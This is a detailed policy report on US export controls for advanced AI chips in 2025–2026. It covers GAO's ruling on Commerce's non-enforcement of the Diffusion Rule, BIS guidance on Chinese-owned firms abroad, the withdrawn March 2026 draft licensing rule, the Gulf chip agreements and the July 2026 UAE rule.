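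GAO issued its decision, B-337935, on May 12, 2026, and treated the two parts of the announcement differently. It agreed that the planned repeal was not ready for review, because it knew of no steps Commerce had taken to carry out the repeal. By then BIS had sent a replacement draft to the White House and withdrawn it, but Commerce had replied to GAO before that.

GAO disagreed with Commerce about the order not to enforce the rule. It reasoned that the court's test determines when a private party can sue an agency, not what Congress may review. The order was also complete when Commerce issued it. Commerce had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments, and there was no later stage for a final decision.

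The remaining exception was for internal procedures. Agencies constantly choose which violations to pursue, and Commerce cited two immigration cases in which GAO had found that enforcement policies were not rules under the Act. In one, the Justice Department had ordered prosecutors to pursue everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO answered that the order had not changed the migrants' legal rights or obligations. It instead compared Commerce's action to a case in which the federal credit union regulator had dropped a reporting requirement through a press statement. Commerce had suspended licensing and reporting duties for a whole industry, and had told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

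The distinction is a fine one, since the announcement didn't change the text of the Diffusion Rule either. GAO's reasoning depends on how broadly Commerce acted. In an earlier case about student loans, the Education Department had suspended some penalties for a year, but borrowers still owed their payments and interest. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside the whole Diffusion Rule for everyone, with no end date.

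### What the decision meant in practice

GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress before it took effect. But GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule, as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out, so exporters saw little immediate change.

GAO's decision mattered more in Congress, where it could lead to a vote. In May 2025 the Senate had voted 51 to 46 to use the fast procedure for agency actions that GAO had found to be rules, according to the legislative tracker LegiList. The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026) lists several successful disapprovals that began with a GAO finding. But those overturned Biden administration land management plans, so President Trump had little reason to veto them. To disapprove the non-enforcement policy, Congress would have needed Trump to sign a resolution against his own administration,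 or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. For example, if an exporter sold 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in June 2025, the text of the rule probably required a license, because the sale was well above the small-order limit of about 1,700 chips a year. BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement, and an exporter without a license could argue that it had relied on the press release. But a case would remain possible until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. Companies that later serviced or resold the chips could also face liability under General Prohibition 10.

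### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The most serious confusion was over the 2023 license requirement, which predates the Diffusion Rule and is based on where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. After May 2025, it was unclear whether the requirement still applied to, for example, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company.

The doubt came from how BIS had written the Diffusion Rule. The 2023 requirement had been in section 744.23 of the export regulations, which restricts particular users and uses. For the most restricted chips, the Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6 and merged it into the new worldwide license requirement. A company that had needed a license because of its Chinese parent now needed one because everyone did. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a literal reader could conclude that both requirements had lapsed.

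Under that reading, the Malaysian subsidiary would, oddly, have needed a license for weaker chips but not for the best ones, because BIS had moved the requirement only for the most restricted chips and left it in place for a weaker group. There were other reasons to doubt the reading. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* said the older chip controls were unaffected. In its rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register (2026) that January, BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. That suggests BIS thought the license requirement still existed, although the rule covered how officials should review applications and did not directly address who had to apply.

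#### The guidance of May 31, 2026

An anonymous paper dated Friday, May 29, 2026, circulated in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that BIS responded with unexpected guidance that Sunday.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licenses. BIS reasoned that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy had never covered it. BIS now described that policy as applying to the rule's "new compliance requirements", whereas in May 2025 it had simply told officials not to enforce the rule. The guidance also relied on section 742.6 as the Diffusion Rule had rewritten it, so BIS was enforcing the new text against one group of buyers and ignoring it for the rest.

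BIS let "bona fide" data center operators keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice", but did not define which operators qualified. It also referred companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. On June 17, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered servers and other products containing the chips.

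#### How many chips were sold

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies bought this way. One industry source told Reuters it was in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought that Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale. Nvidia replied that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because Commerce had already imposed the license requirement on it by letter. This makes large direct sales by Nvidia less likely, but many of its chips reach customers through server makers, and Nvidia's statement does not show what those companies were allowed to do.

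*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, treats the guidance as evidence of a large breach and calls for a congressional investigation. It points to a surge in chip orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries. But data center construction was also booming in the region, so the orders alone do not show who was buying. The brief calls the sales illicit but also says they passed through a loophole that Commerce had created. According to BIS, there was no loophole, and any unlicensed sale was a violation. An exporter accused of a violation could point out that BIS had taken a year to clarify its position.

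#### The remaining gap for chip factories

The guidance left a related problem unsolved. In January 2025 BIS had also issued a rule for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, after Huawei used a front company to order possibly millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Under this rule, foundries had to presume that an advanced chip was in the most restricted group unless they carried out certain checks on the customer.

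The presumption has an effect only if chips in that group need a license for their destination. Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, a foundry that had done none of the checks could ship to an unfamiliar company in Singapore without a license. The 2023 requirement would still have applied if that company had a Chinese owner, but front companies are set up to hide their owners.

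McGuire raised this gap when BIS issued the guidance. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) summarizes a July letter to Kessler in which Warren also raised it and used her powers under the Export Control Reform Act to demand BIS's records by August 7. BIS tightened the foundry rule in November 2026, in the same regulation that repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

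## What the March 2026 draft would have required

BIS sent its first draft of the promised replacement to the White House in February 2026 but never published it. According to press reports, the draft would have required a US license to export advanced AI chips to almost any country, with stricter conditions for larger orders. Buyers of the largest quantities would have had to involve their governments and, according to some reports, invest in American AI infrastructure.

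### How the contents became known

Bloomberg first reported the draft on March 5, citing people familiar with it. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) describes regulations that would require US permission for "virtually all exports" of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing in AI data centers. The same day, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* that conditions would apply to "large numbers of chips", citing a document Reuters had seen. A longer version of their story gives the numbers.

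The *Financial Times* also reported on the draft. *The United States is considering "globalizing" the approval system* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg reports. Much of the other coverage repeats Bloomberg or Reuters, so articles that give the same figure often do not independently confirm it.

Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* cites a source who said that the draft was 129 pages long and was BIS's sixth version. It had left the Commerce Department, a step that requires Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature, and the Office of Management and Budget had until Thursday, March 12, to send back the results of the review by other agencies.

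An administration official nevertheless described the draft to Axios as a "very, very early set of ideas". That is hard to reconcile with its being a sixth version that had already gone through the Secretary's office. But other departments had been reading it for only about a week and could have asked for large changes. Bloomberg warned that the rule might change substantially or never appear. The reported conditions are therefore best understood as what BIS wanted in late February, not necessarily what the government as a whole would have adopted.

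Commerce had promised "a much simpler rule" in 2025. The page count is a poor test of that promise, since a replacement rule has to list every passage it deletes or rewrites. But people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it too seemed quite burdensome (Freifeld, 2026).

### The Diffusion Rule's file number

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the draft under the Diffusion Rule's identification number, RIN 0694-AJ90. A US rulemaking keeps the same number through all its stages. BIS (2025) gave this number for the Diffusion Rule in a notice about a public briefing, and the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists it beside a planned rule called "Implementation of the AI Action Plan Through Export Controls". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) also identifies the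 February filing as a continuation of the Diffusion Rule's rulemaking.

The number confirms that the draft was the replacement Commerce had promised in May 2025. In its statement of priorities, Commerce planned to use this file to "formally rescind" the Diffusion Rule and set up a new framework for exporting US technology securely. Its spring 2025 agenda had mentioned rescinding only "portions" of the rule.

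But a plain repeal would have had the same number, so the number is not evidence of what the new framework contained. It also does not show whether BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's unenforced worldwide license requirement and replaced only the exceptions and caps around it, or deleted everything and wrote a new requirement. Exporters would have faced the same obligation either way. The press reports do not settle which method BIS chose, because they describe the draft's effect and not its wording.

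Commerce had planned an interim final rule, but Chemical Facility Security News describes the February filing as a final rule. A final rule might have left companies without a chance to comment.

### How the draft measured an order

Press reports give the draft's thresholds in Nvidia GB300s, which were among the company's most powerful products at the time. Nvidia uses the name for a module with two graphics processors, but the reports use it for a single processor. Nvidia sells these processors mainly in racks of 72, so 1,000 would fill about 14 racks and 200,000 nearly 2,800. One GB300 processor has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the draft's thresholds can't be compared directly with the H100 figures for the Diffusion Rule.

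BIS probably set the thresholds in terms of computing power rather than numbers of one Nvidia product. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, reported for Bloomberg that approval would have depended partly on how much computing power each end user wanted. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis of the leaked terms, also interprets the lowest threshold as 1,000 GB300s or other chips of equal capacity. If so, the GB300 figures are conversions, like the 50,000 H100s given as a country's allocation under the Diffusion Rule.

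### Orders of up to 1,000 chips

A buyer of up to 1,000 GB300s would have faced a fairly quick review, according to *Washington* (2026), an article in the data center and telecommunications trade magazine Capacity. Wallstreetcn reports that some of these orders could have been exempt.

According to Alper and Nellis, an exemption would have required the exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, to monitor the chips, and the buyer to agree to use software that stopped the chips from linking with others to form a cluster. Without an exemption, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a license.

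The software condition makes sense as a barrier to training large AI models, because developers split that work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Chips that cannot communicate can still run existing models for customers or train small ones. The condition would also have made it harder to build a large cluster from many small purchases. Under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, BIS relied on the buyer's signed statement about its total purchases and did not restrict how the buyer connected the chips.

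It is less clear how the condition would have worked for the GB300, because Nvidia links the 72 processors in each rack before delivery. A ban on any connection between chips would have made the exemption useless for the GB300, even though the press used that product to describe the exemption. BIS may have meant only connections between racks, or clusters above a certain size, but Alper and Nellis do not give a definition.

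They also do not explain what the exporter would have had to monitor. The Fudan analysis suggests that the government might have required chips to report their location, but this is a guess based on other proposals. Two bills introduced in Congress in May 2025, both titled the Chip Security Act, would have required such reporting. Any monitoring would have been a significant change for chipmakers, because it would have given them continuing responsibility for chips they had already sold.

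### Orders of more than 1,000 chips

Buyers planning larger clusters would have needed what Capacity calls "pre-clearance" before anyone could apply for an export license. Officials normally examine the buyer as part of the license application, but the draft would have required a separate examination beforehand.

Officials could then have attached conditions that varied by project. Capacity and Wallstreetcn both report that these might have included requiring the buyer to disclose its business model in detail or to let US officials visit its data center.

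The reports do not give BIS's reason for asking about business models. One plausible reason is that a data center's owner may not be its user. A bank that buys 5,000 chips for its own work poses a different risk from a new company that plans to rent out the same number to customers it has not yet found. BIS had known since 2023 that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Fudan analysis predicts that applicants would have had to name the customers renting their computing power and describe the design of their AI models, but it cites no report for this.

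BIS has export control officers at several US embassies and consulates, and it already visits some foreign buyers to check whether they are using controlled goods as they promised. The draft could have made such a visit a condition of building a data center in countries where most buyers needed no license in March 2026.

The Fudan analysis compares preclearance with the validated end user program, since BIS approves buyers in advance under both. Approval as a validated end user replaces individual licenses, but according to Capacity's description of the draft, a precleared buyer would still have needed a license.

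### More than 200,000 chips in one country

The strictest conditions would have applied when one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, according to Wallstreetcn. That country's government would have had to make strict security commitments to the United States and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure.

Few projects were this large. Wallstreetcn gives the example of Nscale, a British company that had agreed to supply Microsoft with infrastructure containing about 200,000 GB300s in total.

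How BIS counted the chips would have mattered a great deal for such a company. If the threshold applied separately to each owner's chips in each country, a company with 150,000 chips in Norway and 150,000 in Portugal would have stayed below it in both. Two unrelated companies with 150,000 chips each in Norway would also have stayed below it, although the country would then have had 300,000. Neither Wallstreetcn nor Alper and Nellis mention a limit on a country's total, like the Diffusion Rule's country allocations, or a limit that a buyer could not exceed even by meeting further conditions.

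The reports give no ratio for the matching investment. "Matching" suggests a dollar invested in the United States for each dollar spent abroad, but the foreign spending could be measured as the price of the chips alone or the cost of the whole data center, including the building, power supply and cooling. It is also unclear whether money already promised to an American project would have counted.

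The coverage is also inconsistent about who would invest. Alper and Nellis write of "foreign nations" investing, but the headline on an early version of their story refers to foreign firms. Wallstreetcn mentions commitments by companies in one passage and by the buyer's country in another. The distinction matters because a Gulf state can direct a sovereign wealth fund to invest in Texas, while the German government has no comparable fund and cannot simply order a private company to invest there.

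### Where the accounts differ

Bloomberg and Reuters agree that the draft applied worldwide and that its conditions depended on size. They differ on when a foreign government would have had to get involved and what the largest buyers would have had to provide. The table uses Wallstreetcn's summary of the reporting by Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*.

| | Wallstreetcn | Alper and Nellis |
|---|---|---|
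| Up to 1,000 chips | Simple review, with some exemptions | Possible license; exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer's software prevents clustering |
| Larger orders | Preliminary review before a license application; possible disclosure of the business model and site visits | Government assurances for foreign firms that want up to 100,000 chips; possible site visits for installations of up to 200,000 |
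| Largest orders | Security commitments and matching investment | Investment in US data centers or security guarantees |
| Where the top step begins | More than 200,000 chips owned by one company in one country | Exports of 200,000 chips or more |

#### Government assurances

On a literal reading of the Reuters account, a Polish company ordering 5,000 GB300s would have had to ask its government to give assurances to Washington. Alper and Nellis compare these with assurances that the Trump administration had already required from Saudi Arabia. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, the company would have needed preclearance, and its government would have had a role only if the company passed 200,000 chips.

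Bloomberg's later reporting is closer to the Reuters version. Eastland lists government-to-government agreements among the factors that approvals would have depended on, and does not limit them to the largest orders. The draft may have required a basic assurance at the middle level and a more demanding one at the top, and Bloomberg's sources may have emphasized the second. The news organizations may also have learned of different versions, since BIS had written six.

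The figure of 100,000 could also be either the upper end of a range in which assurances were required or the most that a firm could buy with assurances alone before BIS also required site visits. Its resemblance to the Diffusion Rule's limit of about 100,000 H100s with government assurances may be a coincidence, because that limit applied to a country and the draft's apparently applied to a firm.

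#### Investment and security

The most important disagreement is over whether the largest buyers could choose between investment and security guarantees. If they could, Japan might have satisfied BIS by guaranteeing the chips' security, without investing in the United States. If BIS required both, no country could have hosted a data center of this size without investing in the American AI industry, however good its security was.

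Reuters consistently used the word "or", including in its stories about the withdrawal eight days later, and its reporters had seen a document. That gives its version some extra weight. But a news agency compressing a long regulation into one sentence may write "or" for conditions that apply in different circumstances. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, the *Financial Times* reported that the buyer's country would have had to commit to investing. The Fudan analysis states firmly that both conditions applied, and Tom's Hardware concludes that orders of this size would "essentially mandate" investment, but both were interpreting press reports and add no evidence. Based on public information, BIS was certainly considering investment as one of the conditions, but it is uncertain whether a buyer could have avoided it.

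### From about 40 countries to nearly the whole world

Many reports said the draft would extend chip controls from about 40 countries to nearly all countries. Capacity, for example, calls it "a dramatic expansion of existing export controls". This is correct relative to the controls that BIS was enforcing in March 2026, which were the restrictions of 2022 and 2023. Those restrictions remained in place after the May 2025 announcement, as the law firm O'Melveny pointed out at the time.

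The draft's geographic reach was roughly the same as the Diffusion Rule's. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule had already imposed a worldwide license requirement on the same kinds of chips.

The larger change was in the treatment of allies. Under the Diffusion Rule, a German company could have bought 3,000 chips after signing one certification. Alper and Nellis describe the draft as a marked departure from the premise that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions. Tom's Hardware likewise read the reported rules as requiring advance authorization for any order above 1,000 GB300s, including orders from the 18 allies. On that reading, the same German company would have needed preclearance and a license.

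The draft might have been better for a Malaysian company than the Diffusion Rule, under which the company would have competed with other Malaysian buyers for a fixed national allocation. The reported requirements depend on the size of the purchase and do not sort friendly countries into groups. The draft appears to have addressed Commerce's 2025 complaint about "second-tier status" by increasing the requirements for first-tier countries.

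### China, embargoed countries and model weights

The draft would not have affected blacklisted countries such as Russia, according to Alper and Nellis, because existing rules kept US AI chips from them. The Trump administration handled China separately. In December 2025 it agreed to let China receive Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chips, and BIS set the terms in its January 2026 rule on the H200. Alper and Nellis wrote in March that national security requirements had held up the shipments and might deter China from buying the chips.

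Reuters does not include a revenue share among the draft's conditions. Wallstreetcn's description of the draft mentions that Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 25% of its revenue from certain H200 sales, but that arrangement came out of the separate negotiations over H200 licenses.

The draft seen by Reuters "did not touch on" model weights, which the Diffusion Rule had controlled. The effect of that omission would have depended on how much of the Diffusion Rule BIS repealed. If the draft repealed the whole rule, as Commerce's statement of priorities promised, the control on weights would have disappeared. If BIS repealed only portions of it, as it had planned in spring 2025, the control could have stayed in the regulations, and developers would have had to ask whether BIS still intended not to enforce it. The first outcome seems more likely, since BIS would probably not have left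 such a large control in place by accident.

### What the reports leave open

It is uncertain how BIS would have treated American cloud companies, which own many of the largest data centers outside the United States. Capacity writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have needed the same licenses as their foreign competitors, but it does not attribute this to the draft or to anyone who had read it. Alper and Nellis connect government assurances specifically with "foreign firms", which might mean that American companies would have had an easier route. The Diffusion Rule had given them an easier route through universal VEU status.

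Wallstreetcn describes a threshold based on the chips that a company owns, while Eastland describes reviews based on the computing power that each end user wants. In Nscale's contract with Microsoft, Nscale would be the owner and Microsoft the main user. The same servers could therefore have counted toward the British company's total under the first definition or the American company's under the second.

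Without something like the Diffusion Rule's manufacturing exception, a worldwide license requirement could also have forced Nvidia to get licenses just to have its products assembled. BIS presumably intended to avoid this, but Reuters and Capacity do not discuss the issue.

The reports also contain little about how officials would have decided on applications. Eastland writes that the licensing office would have conducted "case-by-case reviews". This may refer to the BIS review policy of that name, which has no presumption for or against approval, or it may mean only that someone would have read each application. Compared with its position under the Diffusion Rule, a company planning a data center might have had no ceiling, but also no presumption in its favor and no known deadline for an answer.

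## Commerce's denial, the Gulf agreements and the withdrawal

The Commerce Department responded to Bloomberg's report in a post on X the same day, March 5, 2026. It denied that it was going back to the Diffusion Rule but confirmed that officials were discussing new rules, and it named the US agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia as the model. It withdrew the draft eight days later.

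### The statement on X

In the post, which Tom's Hardware quotes at greatest length, Commerce mentioned reporting that day that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule and replied, "We will not. It was burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous."

Commerce wrote that it was "committed to promoting secure exports of the American tech stack", meaning chips and the software and services that run on them. It continued, "We successfully advanced exports through our historic Middle East agreements", and added that "there are ongoing internal government discussions about formalizing that approach".

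In these passages Commerce did not dispute any particular detail of the press reports, such as the worldwide license requirement, and it did not mention investment. Tom's Hardware took the post as confirmation that large buyers would have to invest in US AI infrastructure. That is a reasonable inference from what the two Gulf states had agreed to, but the agreements also covered security and who would run the data centers. What Commerce wanted to formalize therefore depends on the terms of the agreements, which the governments published only in part.

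### The agreement with the UAE

The two governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" on May 15, 2025, while President Trump was in Abu Dhabi. Companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule's license requirements that same day.

The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) is four paragraphs long. The United States agreed to support a 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, which would meet "robust US security standards". (Developers describe large data centers by the electric power they need.) The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and set up a working group within 30 days. The framework does not specify a number of chips or a sum of money, and it does not define the security standards.

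According to the US Commerce Department's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Only US "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments would tighten the checks on customers.

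Neither document explicitly bars Chinese AI companies from renting computing power on the campus. But approving the providers and checking their customers would give US officials a way to keep Chinese companies out, which the 2023 controls on physical shipments did not provide.

The planned quantities come from unnamed officials. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. At one point before Trump's trip, the plan was for about 100,000 a year. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026), of the Middle East Institute, estimates that one gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. On that estimate, filling the campus would take about five years of shipments at the maximum rate.

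#### Dollar-for-dollar investment

The UAE also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Fortune (2025) puts the country's annual economic output at roughly $540 billion, so the pledge averages about a quarter of that output each year. By October 2025 the UAE had not divided the total into specific projects.

According to NDTV, the matching condition required the UAE to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received, and the timing of licenses would depend partly on its investment plans. Tom's Hardware instead reported that the UAE would invest a dollar in US AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home, which would cost it more. Press accounts of the March 2026 draft also leave unclear which of these measures would apply.

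BIS confirmed the matching commitment in a July 2026 press release. It wrote that the UAE had reaffirmed the framework's investment commitments, including one "to make matching investments" in US AI infrastructure, but did not explain how to calculate the match. The published framework contains no such commitment, so the two governments presumably agreed to more than they released.

A matching investment differs from a fee because the investor owns what it pays for. But a buyer of $1 billion worth of chips would need at least $2 billion in capital, and US policy would determine where half of it went.

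### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

The Saudi agreement took longer. During Trump's May 2025 visit, Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the figure to almost $1 trillion when he came to Washington in November, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025). The two countries also signed a memorandum of understanding on AI.

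The next day, November 19, their foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The State Department's *Joint Statement* (2025) mentions the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and "high-value investments", but gives no quantities or conditions. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) comments that some observers might see such language as mostly "agreements to make agreements", although the visit also produced an approval of chip exports.

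The White House describes the Saudi money as general investment in American infrastructure, technology and industry, and does not tie it to chip shipments. The link between chips and investment was much looser than for the UAE, at least in public. Saudi Arabia did have to give government assurances, according to the document Alper and Nellis describe.

"Formalizing that approach" could therefore have meant requiring strictly matched investment, as with the UAE, or accepting government assurances and a general pledge to invest. This difference might explain why Reuters described investment and security guarantees as alternatives in the draft, but that is a guess.

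### From announcement to delivery

BIS issued the first licenses for Nvidia chips under the UAE agreement in the autumn of 2025, nearly five months after the announcement. A US official told Bloomberg that the licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount. The licenses covered only American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, and not G42. Microsoft also received approvals, and it already had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the country under licenses from the Biden administration.

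Local companies had to wait until November 19, when Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Soliman estimates that 35,000 GB300s is about 7% of what a 1-gigawatt data center would hold.

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still unsettled. People familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions to Bloomberg (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*). Two months later, Soliman was still urging Commerce to publish the conditions and set a timetable from approval to delivery.

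Some of the companies' own promises are public. G42 agreed to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft in 2024. Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as showing US officials the American chips in the UAE in real time, with cryptographic tracking of every task that G42's cluster runs. The embassy is promoting the partnership, and the system is a pilot, so this description is better evidence of what G42 intends than of what the system can do. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, calls the system voluntary.

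The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. That was a year after the partnership was announced and two months after Commerce wrote on X that it had "successfully advanced exports". Some chips may have arrived before he spoke, but the success Commerce claimed in March was probably mostly signed agreements and licenses.

### The same terms for allies

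The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, and the Biden administration had been slow to grant them. The 2025 agreements offered both countries relief from this restriction in return for commitments that included investment.

Unlike Gulf companies, German and Japanese companies could buy the same chips without a license in March 2026. Offering Germany and Japan the Gulf terms would have reduced their access to chips, even though the same terms increased Abu Dhabi's, because BIS would first have had to impose or enforce a license requirement on them.

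Secretary Lutnick had suggested something similar a few weeks after the Gulf trip. He told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator" and an approved American company also ran the cloud service. If applied to Europe, that condition would have been harsher than anything in the press accounts of the draft, which do not mention a requirement to use American operators.

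The draft also seems to have been milder than the UAE agreement on investment, so if BIS was formalizing the Gulf approach, it was changing it. The UAE had to match the value of its chip shipments with investment, apparently from the first licenses on. The draft's investment condition reportedly began at 200,000 GB300s, so a foreign company buying 35,000, as G42 did, would have been far below the threshold.

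### Disagreement within the administration

A White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" and was out of line with the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI. Another administration official, who had called the draft a very early set of ideas, said that any eventual policy would follow the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. BIS had titled the draft "AI Action Plan Implementation", so it presumably thought the draft already followed the plan.

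An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0", but chip companies had an interest in defeating the proposal, and comparing it with a rule the president had rejected was an effective way to attack it. The White House official's objection is better evidence of a split, because Lutnick had approved the draft before it left the Commerce Department.

The White House official's objection is less clear. Axios reports that Trump sees chip exports as a bargaining tool and would probably want some control over how much each country receives. A worldwide license requirement would have given him that control. The White House may have preferred to negotiate country by country, without published conditions that every buyer could cite, or it may have considered the requirements too heavy for American exporters. Axios' reporting fits either explanation.

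Officials had already disagreed about the UAE agreement in 2025. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", and cited Huawei's efforts to win Gulf customers as a reason to approve exports faster. According to NDTV, Huawei was offering only a few thousand older chips, along with remote access to better systems in China. Some of Sacks's colleagues took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not yet compete at scale. Some also thought that the United States had received too little for raising the annual number of chips to 500,000, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions.

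### The withdrawal on March 13

On March 13, the website of OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, showed that the review had ended and Commerce had withdrawn the rule. The draft had been under review for 15 days, based on the dates in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the posting gave no reason and that a Commerce spokesperson did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

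In a later version of the story, Freifeld quotes an unnamed US official: "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft." The official added that the discussions described in earlier reports had all been preliminary. Any rule under OIRA review is a draft, so that does not explain why Commerce withdrew this one. The word "remains" left open the possibility that the rule would return. "Supposed" is misleading, because BIS had formally submitted the document for review.

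A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected different views within the administration about how to achieve global AI supremacy and deal with national security concerns. This is the best explanation available, and it fits both the White House objection and the timing, since the results of other agencies' review were due on March 12. But the former official did not claim to know how the decision was made. The timing would also fit if BIS had received extensive comments and taken the draft back to rewrite it. An agency can withdraw a rule on its own initiative or because the White House has made clear that it will not approve it, and the OIRA listing looks the same in both cases.

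The withdrawal changed nothing for exporters, but it halted what Eastland calls the administration's "most substantive step toward a global chip export strategy" since abandoning the Biden approach.

### Full-stack export packages

On March 16, three days after the withdrawal, Commerce invited companies to propose packages of American AI technology for sale abroad. The invitation was part of the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. The International Trade Administration, Commerce's export promotion agency, runs the program, while BIS remains responsible for licenses.

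A "full-stack" package has five layers, according to an October 2025 request for comments in the Federal Register:

- hardware, including chips, storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labeling data;
- AI models;
- security measures;
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

Proposals also had to name target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centers.

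The US Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium covers every layer and makes a standing offer to buyers worldwide. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a specific opportunity that the program has identified and needs only the layers for that deal. The Commerce Secretary selects consortia after consulting other departments. Those selected may receive help from US officials in foreign negotiations, priority access to federal credit, and priority when BIS reviews their license applications.

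Officials had been preparing the program for eight months, so it does not appear to be a replacement for the draft, despite the timing. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes a rollout with delays and some confusion. The Fudan University analysis treats the draft and the program as separate, parallel initiatives, which seems right. The draft would have determined who needed permission to buy American chips, while the program helps American companies find buyers. Participants in the program still have to comply with export controls.

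The two would still have affected each other. Priority in license reviews helps only where a buyer needs a license. In March 2026, it could help a consortium selling to Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, but it was of little use for most sales to Poland or Japan. If the draft had taken effect, faster reviews would have been an advantage almost everywhere, and companies would have had a much stronger reason to join a government-backed consortium. It is not known whether Commerce intended this.

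Companies had 90 days from April 1 to apply. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), issued on July 6, reports 78 applications, with the Secretary's decisions still to come.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS eventually wrote part of the Gulf approach into its regulations, but only for the UAE. Its *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), effective July 10, lets approved buyers in the country receive advanced chips without a license. The list includes:

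- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers may receive. Restrictions on particular uses and users still apply, and anyone else in the UAE still needs a license. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

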